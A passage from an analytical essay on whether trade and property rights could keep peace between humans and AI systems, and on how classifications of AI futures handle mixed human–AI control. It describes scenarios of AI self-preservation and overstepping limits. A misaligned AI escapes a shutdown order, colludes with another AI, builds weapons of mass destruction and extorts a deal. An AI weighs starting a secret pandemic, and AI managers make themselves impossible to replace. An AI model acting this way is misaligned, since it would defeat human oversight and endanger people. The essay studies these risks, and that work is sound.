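Salib and Goldstein therefore look for rights that benefit both sides, and find them in ordinary commerce. Any sale on credit contains a small prisoner's dilemma. If the buyer and seller both deal honestly, each gets a payoff of 3. But a buyer who keeps the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who keeps the money without delivering can do the same to the buyer. Unless something prevents cheating, sensible people won't trade. If the victim can sue, the cheat ends up with 2 after paying damages and costs, so both sides deal honestly.

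Today AI systems can't sue anyone, courts won't enforce their contracts, and an owner may take whatever its system earns. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue people who damage them or their property. Contracts are of little use without the other two rights. As an example, Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants then grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants, because a debtor imprisoned by the Inquisition couldn't repay a loan.

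They would withhold some other rights. An AI system would have no right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its affairs private, because any of these could let its strength grow quickly or in secret. They make no strong prediction about voting rights. They point out that non-citizens can't vote in many elections, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, since that would undo the benefits of trading with them.

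Humans and AI systems couldn't simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be no court left to hear the case. But a court can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and the two sides can make such trades repeatedly. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, they will each have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades. That is more than either would have got from a surprise attack at the start, if the attack were worth 5,000 points and ended the trading for good.

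That count assumes that trade never breaks down for other reasons. Suppose instead that each trade has a chance *p* of being the last. Future trade is then worth

3 / *p*

on average, which is more than 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.06%. If the two sides trade once a day, this means that the chance of a breakdown must stay below about 20% a year. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for this kind of discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but above that threshold no number of rounds is enough. More valuable trade would help a great deal. If each day's trade were worth 30 to each side, peace would still pay at any chance of breakdown up to 89% a year.

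A known end date makes the bargain even harder to keep. If both sides know which trade will be the last, neither risks losing future trade by attacking then, so each has a reason to do so, and to attack earlier if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace requires trading with no fixed end. In the three-round game in their appendix, an AI system that kept its earlier profits would attack in the third round. The game seems to favour peace because trading earns 12 in total and a surprise attack earns 10, but they count the 10 as everything the attacker ends up with, as if the attack wiped out those profits.

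Even very valuable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each will trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one in six chance is enough. If it is worth 5,001, as it is after 1,667 rounds, each side has to be 99.9% sure. The two sides could easily end up fighting even though both would have preferred to keep the bargain.

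For this reason Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak enough for humans to exploit. Giving up the income from exploiting them would be a costly signal, more believable than a promise. Salib and Goldstein doubt that an early grant is very risky, since people would probably unite to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something frightening. This may understate the risk, because by then AI systems might own much of what people would need to act together.

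There is evidence that trade between groups of people makes violence less likely. In one review of research on international conflict, studies that linked trade with peace outnumbered those that found the opposite by about two to one. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In all these cases, each side had something the other would keep wanting, which may not be true of humans and AI systems.

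### What humans could still sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that trade can keep the peace in the long run only if human labour stays valuable to AI systems. They think it could stay valuable even after AI systems become better than people at every task. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns.

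Similarly, an AI system that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers. It could do the repairs better itself by steering robots, but the chips it used for that wouldn't be available for finding primes.

Unlike a person, an AI system can copy itself, so it is limited by the resources its copies run on. If it is short of advanced chips, it gains from having people do some of the work, because they don't need such chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it. Humanity uses 20 terawatts, or about 2,500 watts per person. If a robot and the computers that steer it could do a worker's job on 1,000 watts, an AI system short of energy would save power by using the robot instead of supporting the worker. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

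They hope that a very capable AI system would build fusion plants, after which chips would be the bottleneck again. That may be right, but making chips takes energy, land and machinery, which people also need. Comparative advantage also implies only that some trade will be worthwhile. It doesn't determine how high wages will be, so the accountant might earn less than her food costs.

People could also sell land and minerals, but only once. Leasing them would bring in money every year, as long as the tenant preferred paying rent to taking the land.

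### Would AI owners respect human property?

An AI system with property rights can save, and if AI owners save more than humans do, they will eventually own nearly everything. Humans wouldn't necessarily be poor. If they owned 1% of an economy 200 times the size of today's, they would have twice as much as all of humanity has now. But a much stronger party could take that property away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI systems to take human property, even if those systems need the rule of law among themselves. They make this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning against building superhuman AI. They think a single AI might well defeat all its competitors and then have no neighbours to keep promises to. If there were several, they could respect one another's property and ignore ours, much as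 a farmer can take a hen's eggs without being seen as a thief who will rob the neighbours. AI systems might also be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or to build a new AI that they all trusted, while humans could not judge whether its design was fair. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world of human owners and superhuman AI systems to a city whose laws put mice in charge. They think it would be safe to predict that the mice would lose, though nobody could say when.

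Guive's blog post *The case for AI property rights* takes the opposite view, that AI owners would protect human property to keep their own secure. Alaska's private and state wealth totals roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and they would easily win a war over it. Guive thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and the economy would collapse. AI systems that saw others seize human property would likewise fear losing their own. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one would still hold if human labour were worthless.

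The bargain holds only if AI owners have no safer place to draw the line on whose ownership they recognise. Guive suggests that one AI might own everything, or that AI owners might recognise only each other, or only those with superhuman skill at making agreements. Guive considers these outcomes unlikely and puts the chance that AI rapidly improves itself through software alone at 5–10%, though the data behind that estimate are very noisy. Guive also doubts that AI systems could trust one another completely, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and an enforcer that two AI systems built together could contain a back door that one of them had hidden.

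Guive argues that strong parties often respect weak ones, and observes that Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach. But Amazon and the ice cream seller live under the same government, which would punish the theft. The American treatment of the Cherokees is a closer parallel to a bargain between humans and AI systems. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Guive says this was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other tribes could no longer take its offers seriously. That may be true, but the government did it anyway, and the settlers' titles to their own farms stayed secure. A society can protect its members' property for a very long time while taking property from outsiders.

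Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem to be right about any world in which AI owners can easily separate human property from their own. Humans would be safer if the two were hard to separate. If every large company had both human and AI shareholders, nobody could seize the humans' shares without alarming the AI systems that owned the rest. Guive also expects property rights to hold up better if many different AI systems gradually join mixed organisations. The worst case would be a sudden meeting between humans and a separate, far stronger AI society, as when Europeans reached Tasmania.

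### Breaches and blackmail

Property rights might also keep the peace by giving AI systems a legal way to get what they want. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an online essay, imagines an AI system of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. Theft or violence could lead people to switch it off, so it would do better to earn money and buy paperclips.

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* replies that a capable AI system will look for ways around the law wherever the law draws the line. In the commenter's example, an AI system could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth, so it would gain by taking the risk. The chance of being caught would have to be above 50% to deter it.

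Future trade changes this calculation. Suppose the system also expects future business worth three times its present wealth, and would lose that too if caught. Behaving leaves it with 4 times its present wealth. Gambling gives it a 60% chance of 5 times, or 3 times on average, so it behaves. This works only if the business would survive the crime. The system would lose this reason to behave if the crime were a pandemic that killed its customers, or if it traded only with other AI systems.

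The commenter also warns that some peaceful settlements are really extortion. The AI system could offer not to start the pandemic in return for money, and both sides would prefer that deal to a fight. But once humans had paid, the same system or another one could soon demand more. Humans who want a stable division of control therefore need to be able to refuse some deals that look better than the alternative.

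### When the two sides depend on each other

The payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's table describe two sides that do not need each other. In a society like Case A or Case B, an attack would also destroy things the attacker needs.

Suppose AI systems run the humans' hospitals and payment networks but no longer need anything from people. Peace gives each side a payoff of 3,600. If only the humans attacked, they would get 3,200, because the hospitals would stop working. If only the AIs attacked, they would get 4,200. In either case, the side that was attacked would get nothing. If both attacked, each would get 500. The humans would prefer peace if the AIs also kept it. But the AIs would do better by attacking, whatever the humans did, and the humans, knowing this, would attack too. When only one side depends on the other, the bargain fails, even though the dependent side wants to keep it.

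If the AIs also need people to build power stations and make chips, the result can change. Suppose peace is worth 4,200 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 2,800 to the attacker, and a war that both start is worth 600 to each. Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful partner, and each will keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 30% likely to do so. But if, over ten years, the AIs learn to run the mines and chip factories with robots, a surprise attack might become worth 4,500 to them, and they would then do better by attacking. Nobody would have broken a promise or changed a law, and the humans might notice only that some factories employ fewer people.

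A bargain can be easier to sustain when it has more parties. Suppose an AI power trades with ten countries, every trade is worth 3 to each partner, and each trading relationship has a 1% chance of ending in any round. Future trade with one country is then worth 300 to the AI power, and trade with all ten is worth 3,000. It would cheat one country to gain 500 if the other nine kept trading, but not if all ten stopped. Each of the other nine would also lose 300 by joining a boycott, even though it had not been cheated. They would be tempted to keep trading, so the humans would first have to keep a bargain among themselves to boycott.

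Several AI systems might not count as separate parties. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies of one system would be a single player if they shared the same goals and could coordinate. Vaid's experiments suggest that copies may behave alike even without agreeing to.

### When AI systems bargain with one another

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a forecast in story form about AI systems with different goals. Going into 2027, the American company OpenBrain is only a month ahead of two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned. The White House orders its shutdown, but Agent-4 escapes and joins forces with Deep-1, the Chinese company DeepCent's system. Deep-1 accepts because it would otherwise almost certainly lose to the leading American system.

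Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, secretly build weapons of mass destruction, then reveal them to Elara-3, the Elaris Labs system, which the author imagines as aligned with humans. In replies to readers on the AI Futures Project blog, the author explains that the two systems plan to attack at once if Elara-3 refuses a deal. They prefer a deal because they don't expect to win, and they lose little by revealing the weapons because Elara-3 has no time to disarm them. The AI systems then design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce a public arms-control treaty among governments and a secret agreement that divides resources among the AI systems. Other countries sign the treaty because they would otherwise face war or lose their power, and because every AI system is urging them to.

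The story shows how AI systems could agree on terms that greatly affect humans without consulting them. It isn't evidence that any of this will happen, and its author doesn't expect events to follow it exactly. One reader on the AI Futures Project blog summed up the ending as humanity keeping the Earth while Agent-4 and Deep-2 take the stars. The reader thought humans would be left holding "a Toy Steering Wheel", since Consensus-1 could learn to manage what human leaders saw. Consensus-1 also closely resembles the jointly built AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which humans aren't skilled enough to inspect.

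A party with little chance of winning can still get good terms if a war would be destructive. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%. If one side had only a 10% chance of winning, it could expect 8% from the war and the other side 72%, so any split that gave the weaker side between 8% and 28% would be better for both than fighting.

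The same calculation could protect humans if somebody bargains for them. In the story, humans depend on Elara-3 to do this. If Elara-3 had been as misaligned as Agent-4, the AI systems could have reached an equally stable agreement that gave humans nothing.

### What a change in strength does

A division that both sides accept today may become unacceptable to one of them once it grows stronger. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources whenever it was fought, and humans would have an 80% chance of winning it today but only a 20% chance in ten years. Humans could expect 64% of all resources from fighting today, so they will refuse any smaller share. In ten years the AIs could expect 64% from fighting, so they will accept no division that gives humans more than 36%, and no fixed division can satisfy both sides for the whole ten years.

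The shares could change over time, with humans taking 70% now and 30% later. But humans who foresaw this would have a reason to fight now, while they could expect to secure 64%. Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. The AIs could promise not to use their future strength, but nobody could enforce that promise once they were stronger.

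Trade could remove humans' reason to attack now if it makes total resources grow fast enough. Suppose the total is 100 today and peaceful trade would triple it in ten years. Humans might then hold 26%, halfway between the 16% they could expect from a war at that point and the most that the AIs would allow. That share would be worth 78, which is more than the 64 that humans could win by going to war today, assuming that they couldn't match the growth after destroying the AIs. Humans would therefore do better to wait, even though they would grow relatively weaker. This only works if the AIs' advantage stops growing before they are certain to win a war at no cost. Otherwise the AIs could take everything, and humans would keep only what the AIs chose to leave them, however large the total.

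Giving AI systems rights could help them become overwhelmingly strong. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, war with moderately powerful AIs is almost certain, and rights can only postpone it. If so, the case for rights is strong. Suppose humans would lose a war fought now half the time, but would always lose a later war against AI systems that had used their rights to grow overwhelmingly strong. If war now is certain without rights, granting them reduces the risk of defeat as long as the chance of the later war is below 50%. But if the chance of war now is only 20%, humans would lose 10% of the time without rights, and granting them would help only if the later war were less than 10% likely. Much of the case for rights therefore depends on the first table, where attacking is always the best move.

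They would reduce the danger by attaching duties to the rights. AI systems could improve their own abilities only under human oversight, and they couldn't buy weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how far a breach helped an AI system towards overwhelming power, since many breaches would do no immediate harm. People would also keep some means of making a war damaging to AI systems. An off switch that sometimes failed would still be a deterrent. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, because losing the chips would hurt AI systems more than people. Enforcing the duties would require courts, inspectors and police who can act against a rich AI owner. A way of destroying the chip factories would work without them, as long as the AI systems couldn't disable it first.

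The arrangements in the four reference cases depend on enforcement to different degrees.

| Bargain | What keeps it | How a shift in strength undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated small trades | Each side wants the next trade | One side no longer needs what the other sells |
| Loans and long contracts | A court that both sides obey | The stronger side can ignore a judgment |
| A charter | Courts and police, and a substitute operator | The authority can no longer replace or overrule the operator |
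| A border between territories | Each side can make an invasion too costly | Better weapons or faster growth make an invasion cheap |
| Seats and vetoes on a council | Each side needs the other's agreement to act | The stronger side acts without the council |
| A promise not to attack | The value of the other bargains | The weakening side strikes first, or the growing side strikes later |

Agreements on repeated trade and well-defended borders can last without an outside enforcer. A council can too, but only while neither side can get its way alone. When trades are small, either side can notice a breach and stop trading before it loses much. Loans, long contracts and charters need an outside enforcer, since one side does its part first and has to trust the other for years afterwards.

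Salib and Goldstein point out that law can also support a self-enforcing bargain by helping each side predict what the other is likely to do. A court with no army can help two sides keep the peace if both already prefer peace and only doubt each other, but it can't hold a side to a bargain that is no longer in its interest. An enforcer able to hold the strongest AI systems to a bargain would have to be stronger than they are, and humans would then depend on their terms with the enforcer.

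## How do existing classifications of AI futures sort mixed cases?

Writers on AI have sorted possible futures into types since at least 2017, but few had a lasting bargain between humans and AI systems in mind. The five classifications below each start from a different question, so a world of separate human and AI territories counts as a utopia in one and as a form of disempowerment in another.

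### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Probably the best-known list is in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve ways the world might look long after the race to advanced AI. He chose the scenarios to span the range of possibilities, not to cover every one. He first asks the reader seven questions, such as whether superintelligence should exist and whether humans or machines should be in control. The scenarios differ on several of these questions at once. Grouped by control alone, based on his descriptions, they look like this.

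| Who is in control | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Humans | Egalitarian utopia (robots do the work, nobody owns property, and superintelligence doesn't exist); enslaved god (humans confine a superintelligence and use it); 1984 (a surveillance state bans some AI research); reversion (people return to a pre-technological life) |
| Humans, in part | Gatekeeper; protector god |
| AI systems | Libertarian utopia (property rights keep the peace); benevolent dictator; zookeeper (an AI keeps some unhappy humans) |
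| No humans left | Conquerors (AI gets rid of humans); descendants (AI replaces them gently); self-destruction (humanity dies out before it builds superintelligence) |

The gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to stop anyone from building another one, with as little interference as possible. It might begin by spreading the idea that people should run their own affairs, then sabotage research or erase researchers' memories. Humans decide everything else, and the gatekeeper wouldn't stop them from causing great suffering or going extinct. The protector god looks after people in secret. Tegmark imagines it giving Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s after learning what he planned. People make most of their own decisions, and many doubt that it exists.

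Humans have part of the control under both a gatekeeper and a protector god, but in very different ways. Under a gatekeeper, there is one matter they can't decide, and they know roughly which one it is. Under a protector god, they can't decide any matter the AI cares enough about to intervene in, and they don't know which matters those are.

Case A, human government with an AI-run economy, fits more than one scenario. If people own the economy, it resembles the egalitarian utopia until AI systems become cleverer than people, and then the enslaved god. If AI systems own it, the libertarian utopia is closer, and the table would list AI systems rather than humans as in control. But Tegmark's enslaved god is a single system, and he expects that if competing humans each controlled one, whoever believed theirs was stronger would be tempted to strike first. He also thinks cautious controllers could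 use only the inventions they understood and could build themselves, which would rule out much of what happens in Case A.

Case C, separate territories, is Tegmark's libertarian utopia. It divides the Earth into machine zones full of factories and computers, mixed zones, and human-only zones that ban machines as intelligent as people. Competing superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, and nobody else can challenge them. Their only common rule protects private property, including human property. The human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on never to sell land there to non-humans. In the mixed zones, most human landowners sold AI systems a small part of their land for a permanent income.

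Tegmark gives several reasons why this might not last. The AI systems might merge, or one might defeat the rest. They would need nothing from humans except land, which they could get by persuasion, for instance by encouraging political campaigns to lift the ban on sales. Even someone who strongly opposed the machines might sell land to save a sick child.

Case B, infrastructure under a charter, has no real match. The gatekeeper comes closest because it has one limited task and leaves the rest to humans, but nobody can withdraw the gatekeeper's charter. Case D has no match, since humans and AI systems don't vote together in any of the twelve scenarios.

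Tegmark wanted to get people talking about which future they would like, and vivid stories suit that purpose better than neat categories. His *Superintelligence survey* (2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 respondents, including who they thought should be in control and which of the twelve societies they preferred. But a respondent whose ideal was a mixed council could not have picked any of them.

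Some later writers use Tegmark's list as a classification, but it works less well for that purpose. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) puts the libertarian and egalitarian utopias in one row, as peaceful coexistence with or without private property. Both are peaceful, but AI systems hold most of the wealth and power in the libertarian utopia, while humans govern the egalitarian one and superintelligence doesn't exist there. The paper also describes its scenarios as ones in which humans and AI don't blend, although the mixed zones in Tegmark's libertarian utopia are full of cyborgs and uploaded minds.

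### Who makes the biggest decisions

Researchers who compared seven published stories of AI takeover defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and their goals aren't desirable by human standards. They sorted the stories by how suddenly AI capabilities jump, whether one AI system takes over or many, and what goals the systems have.

Under this definition, Case A is a takeover if the decisions of AI-run firms shape the future more than laws do and the firms' AI managers have bad goals. A single chartered power grid in Case B would rarely if ever qualify. In Case C, an AI territory that expanded into space would probably make most of the decisions that matter in the long run. If its goals were bad, this would be a takeover even if the human territory still governed itself undisturbed. Case D is hard to place because the definition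 assumes that a decision belongs either to humans or to AI systems. If AI blocs always vote together and hold 51 of 100 votes, the decisions are clearly theirs. If the blocs are independent and the humans win some motions with one bloc and some with the other, it's unclear whose decisions they are.

Two of the seven stories go through mixed stages. In one, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems gradually take over work such as policing and running companies, and pursue measures like the number of reported crimes instead of what people really want. Humans lose control without a single point of no return. The researchers thought there was perhaps an even chance that the AI systems would leave some humans alone, though mostly disempowered.

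In the other, Andrew Critch's "flash economy", several superintelligent systems appear within months and agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. Each system runs much of one industry. In the first year, many people get free housing and food, and by the second, any state that tries to slow the process falls behind economically. Household life would resemble Case A, while the division of territory would resemble Case C, except that every sector would belong to an AI system. Eventually the systems use up resources that people need to live.

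The researchers made this classification to compare ways things could go badly. In a survey they cite, researchers in AI safety and governance thought that three of the seven stories covered about half of the existential catastrophes that AI might cause. A classification used to decide which catastrophe to prevent doesn't need a separate category for lasting mixtures of human and AI control. But the missing category becomes a problem when people treat every future without a takeover as one under human control.

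### What humans lose

Bales asks what humans would lose if AI systems acquired a great deal of power. He distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement as three forms of disempowerment, each of which comes in degrees. Humans are disenfranchised, for example, to the extent that they lack influence over the shape of civilisation.

Domination requires illegitimate power. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent and the coach acts for their benefit, so the coach has power over them without disempowering them. The AI operator in Case B could be in a similar position if the city's voters had chosen it and could replace it. If they couldn't, it would be harder to call its power legitimate. Some philosophers think that merely being able to control people illegitimately is enough for domination,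 even if nobody ever does so. On that view, an operator that nobody could remove would dominate a city even if it never cut off the electricity. Bales takes no side on this and focuses on power that AI systems actually use.

Bales discusses a case close to Case C. Humans keep most of the Earth's resources, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation. The AI systems might allow this because they care a little about people, or because humans could retaliate with very destructive weapons. Humans could live well and govern themselves, so they are neither dominated nor incapacitated, but Bales still counts them as disenfranchised because they have no say in most of what happens. He concedes that some people would deny that this is disempowerment, and he leaves the question somewhat open.

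A footnote covers something like Case D, a civilisation in which humans and AI systems live intermingled and AI systems have most of the control. Humans would be largely disenfranchised, but Bales thinks this could be just if the AI systems had moral status (their interests mattered for their own sake) and had more influence because they outnumbered humans. It wouldn't follow that people ought to create such systems.

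In Case A, people who live comfortably on a basic income are disenfranchised to the extent that AI-run firms shape society without them, but they are not incapacitated. Whether they are also dominated depends on what the firms can make them do and whether an election could stop the firms from doing so.

Bales's forms of disempowerment handle mixed cases better than the other classifications, mostly because a case can involve one form without the others. But his purpose was narrower. He worked out what would follow if AI systems sought and got substantial power and their goals involved no respect for human flourishing. He found that the most radical kinds of disempowerment depend on very strong assumptions, including AI systems whose goals extend over vast stretches of time and space. A trading system whose only goal is to give good advice about one trade in the next minute has little reason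 to control civilisation. If most AI systems were like that, a lasting division of control would be much easier to imagine.

### Two ways of charting futures

Globaïa's *How It Could Go*, a set of interactive charts for the public, includes one that plots 26 ways humans and AI might coexist, with the control humans retain on the horizontal axis and how well they fare on the vertical. Readers can add eight dots for routes to an AI takeover. Because the chart has two axes, a comfortable life under an AI dictator and a miserable one under a human dictator can appear in different corners. Control is a matter of degree on the chart, so a future doesn't have to be classed as under either human or AI control.

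Mixed cases are hard to place on one axis because it has to represent control over many different things. Suppose that in Case A humans settle 90% of public decisions and 10% of economic ones. In Case C, they settle everything on half of the land and nothing on the other half. In Case D, they get their way on half of all motions. Averaging these figures puts all three cases at 50%. Weighting the economy twice as heavily as the government moves Case A to 37%, though nothing in the world has changed. Case B would be nearer the human end, at least while the authority could withdraw the charter.

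Elsewhere on the page, Globaïa's chart of experts' estimates of how likely AI is to end badly uses different markers because the experts are answering at least four different questions. Different markers would also help with control, since a single position can't show whether humans have kept the government, a territory or some votes.

Globaïa also observes that most of the scenarios involve surrendering control. That count depends on which scenarios somebody chose to draw, so it doesn't show that surrender is more likely than not. Its remark that the bad scenarios are the irreversible ones seems more important. Neither axis measures reversibility, so two futures with equal human control would sit side by side even if people could undo only one of them.

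The other chart, meant for governments, comes from *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It places five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In "The Plateau", progress stalls and smaller, cheaper models spread widely. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate. The study also explores geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff in which AI systems improve themselves. The scenarios have more than one ending, so the same degree of concentration can turn out well or badly. The Plateau, for instance, can end with cheap and useful AI for everybody or with a wave of cyberattacks by people using freely available models.

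Case A is close to one ending of Big AI, "The Agent Economy", in which tireless digital workers drive growth and leave human labour behind. The other ending, "Silicon Blackmail", is relevant to Case B because a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them, and so couldn't withdraw a firm's charter. Cases C and D have no obvious place. A world with five centres of AI development might have five human governments, five AI territories or one mixed council that licenses five laboratories.

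Özcan and colleagues wanted to help officials make decisions in the next few years, and their storylines run to about 2029. One of them, The Plateau, is already out of date, because it has progress flattening by late 2026, whereas AI agents' scores on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index rose steeply that year. The study leaves out AI systems as parties, which is reasonable for officials today because the developers they regulate are companies with human directors. It does include loss of control as a danger, and the Centre for Future Generations' summary of *Advanced AI* warns that existing methods of oversight may fail as models become more capable.

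### The four cases compared

| Classification | Case A: AI-run economy | Case B: charter | Case C: territories | Case D: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's twelve scenarios | Egalitarian utopia or enslaved god if people own the economy; libertarian utopia if AI systems do | No match; gatekeeper is closest | Libertarian utopia | No match |
| Takeover definition | Takeover if firms matter more than laws and their AI managers have bad goals | Almost never a takeover | Takeover if the AI side shapes most of the future and has bad goals | Unclear, unless one side can always outvote the other |
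| Bales's three forms | Partial disenfranchisement, perhaps domination | Domination if nobody can remove the operator | Disenfranchisement without the other two | Disenfranchisement to the extent that AI members prevail |
| Globaïa's chart | Middle of the control axis | Towards human control | Middle of the control axis | Middle of the control axis |
| Centre for Future Generations' scenarios | Big AI, "The Agent Economy" | Big AI, "Silicon Blackmail", if the operator is too strong to replace | No match | No match |

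The Bales and Globaïa classifications can place every case, though Globaïa's chart puts three of them in about the same spot. None of the five classifications reliably separates divisions of control that humans could undo from those they couldn't.

### Recurring faults

Existing classifications often make the mistake of drawing a single line across a gradual change. Suppose a society makes ten major decisions every decade, and AI systems take over one more of the ten in each successive decade, starting with the least important. If a takeover means that AI systems make more than half of the decisions, it happens in the sixth decade. If it means they make one of the three most important, it happens in the eighth, and if it means they make the most important one, in the tenth. People using the same definition could therefore disagree by forty years about when their society lost control. The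 single line does no harm in a scenario where one AI system seizes everything within a week, because all three dates fall in that week, but it does when people use the definition to decide whether they still have time to act.

Several classifications also mix up who decides with whether the result is good. Tegmark's benevolent dictator makes every important decision, and humans can't remove it. Because its goals are good, it isn't a takeover under the two-part definition. If its goals became bad, it would count as one, even though nobody had gained or lost the right to decide anything. The label would be even less stable in a mixed society, because people disagree about what is desirable. Some voters would say that an AI-run economy that closed every coal mine had good goals, and others would say it had bad ones. Forecasters of extinction can ignore this problem, since nearly everyone agrees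 that extinction is bad. A parliament choosing whether to renew an AI operator's charter can't, because bad behaviour by the operator and the inability to remove it are separate risks.

Other classifications count centres of power without distinguishing human from AI control. In the comparison of takeover stories, a "multipolar" future is one where several AI systems take over, so humans have already lost, though the word fits a world of human governments equally well. Özcan and colleagues' concentration axis counts developers, so three companies run by human boards would score the same as three actually run by their AI managers. This omission matters little to a competition regulator today. It would matter more if legislatures adopted something like the A-corp, a proposed company that people own and AI systems run, because the number of companies would then be a very poor guide to how many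 people were making decisions.

The most common fault in these classifications is probably that they treat humanity as one party. Tegmark says the "enslaved god" could produce anything from a global utopia to a brutal regime, depending on which humans controlled it, but humans are in control in all of these versions. Bales applies "disenfranchisement" to the human species as a whole, so a world that followed the whims of one human dictator would not be disenfranchised. He recognises that a small group could use AI to disempower everyone else, but treats this as a separate problem. If five hundred shareholders owned the AI-run economy of Case A and told parliament what to do, the case would still count as human control on most of these schemes.

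Making the same mistake with AI systems can hide humans' bargaining power. Two AI blocs that sometimes disagree can leave the humans on a council with real power, while two that always agree can leave them with none. A classification with one entry for "AI" doesn't distinguish between these councils. These differences matter little in a discussion of extinction, where all humans would share the same fate, but they matter in Cases A to D, where some humans would do much better than others and some AI systems might be on their side.

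## How should mixed cases be classified?

A classification of mixed cases should separate divisions of control that humans could undo from those they couldn't. Published classifications don't reliably do this, and at least five rules could replace them. A mixed case could take its label from the party that makes most of the consequential decisions, the party that controls the domain on which the other domains depend, or the party that can revise the division of control. It could also go into a separate class for mixed cases, or get no label, only a table of who decides what in each domain.

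Two versions of Case A, human government with an AI-run economy, help distinguish these rules. In both, AI managers run forty large, human-owned firms that make nearly everything. In the replaceable version, parliament can dismiss any AI manager for any reason, and a system from another supplier can take over within a week. In the entrenched version, only the AI managers can choose their successors, because the firms' computers reject orders from anyone else to replace a manager. Parliament could pass a law dismissing the managers, but nobody could carry it out. Prices, wages and laws are the same in both countries, and a visitor would probably not notice the difference.

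### Counting decisions

The argument for counting how many decisions humans and AI systems each make is that the count reflects what happens to people. If AI systems settled ninety-nine of every hundred matters that shaped people's lives, it would be strange to call the society human-run because humans settled the remaining one. Researchers could also repeat the count each year to track the trend.

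Anyone classifying a mixed case would have to credit each decision to whoever actually made it, which isn't always obvious. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks Korea campaign in May 2026 that promoted a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of a 1980 massacre. An AI tool allegedly produced the slogan, seven people took the campaign through four stages of approval, and some of them signed without opening the attachments. Counting signatures would attribute the decision to all seven people, though arguably none of them made it.

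Even an accurate count of decisions can mislead, because a party can make very few decisions and still be in control. The AI system that cooled Google's data centres chose new settings about 105,000 times a year, but Google kept control. Weighting decisions by importance would help, but whoever chose the weights could then determine the result. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a paper on what makes human control meaningful, proposes letting AI systems decide routine, low-risk cases alone, provided that human choices truly shape the final outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, for example, the system must let the doctor change it and then act on the change. By that test, AI systems could make most of the decisions in a hospital without controlling it.

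Counting also gives both versions of Case A the same label, since the AI managers make the same decisions in each.

### Finding the domain the others depend on

A party that controls one domain also has some control over the others if it can cut off their resources or stop them from functioning. The East India Company took Bengal's revenue and left the nawab his title, but the title gave him little power afterwards. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how losses in one domain spread to others. People who lose economic power can fund fewer independent media outlets, think tanks and universities, so they also lose political influence. They are then less able to stop AI-oriented capital from capturing the economy and culture, and a captured culture loses the values that might have led people to resist. In this account, losses can start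 in any of the three domains, which is a better reason to examine the links between them than to single one out.

Dependence gives power only to a party that can withhold what others need for longer than they can do without it. Everybody depends on food, but farmers don't govern any rich country, because there are many of them, they compete with one another, and their customers can buy abroad.

Dependence can also be circular. A parliament needs electricity, and the company that runs the grid needs courts to enforce its fuel contracts and police to guard its substations. One way to classify such cases is to compare how long each could last without the other. If parliament's generators have fuel for four days and the grid could run for three months without courts, the grid operator is in the stronger position, though more fuel for the generators could change that.

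### Asking who can change the arrangement

Of the three powers, only the power of revision differs between the two versions of Case A. Parliament has it in the replaceable version, and the AI managers have it over the firms in the entrenched version.

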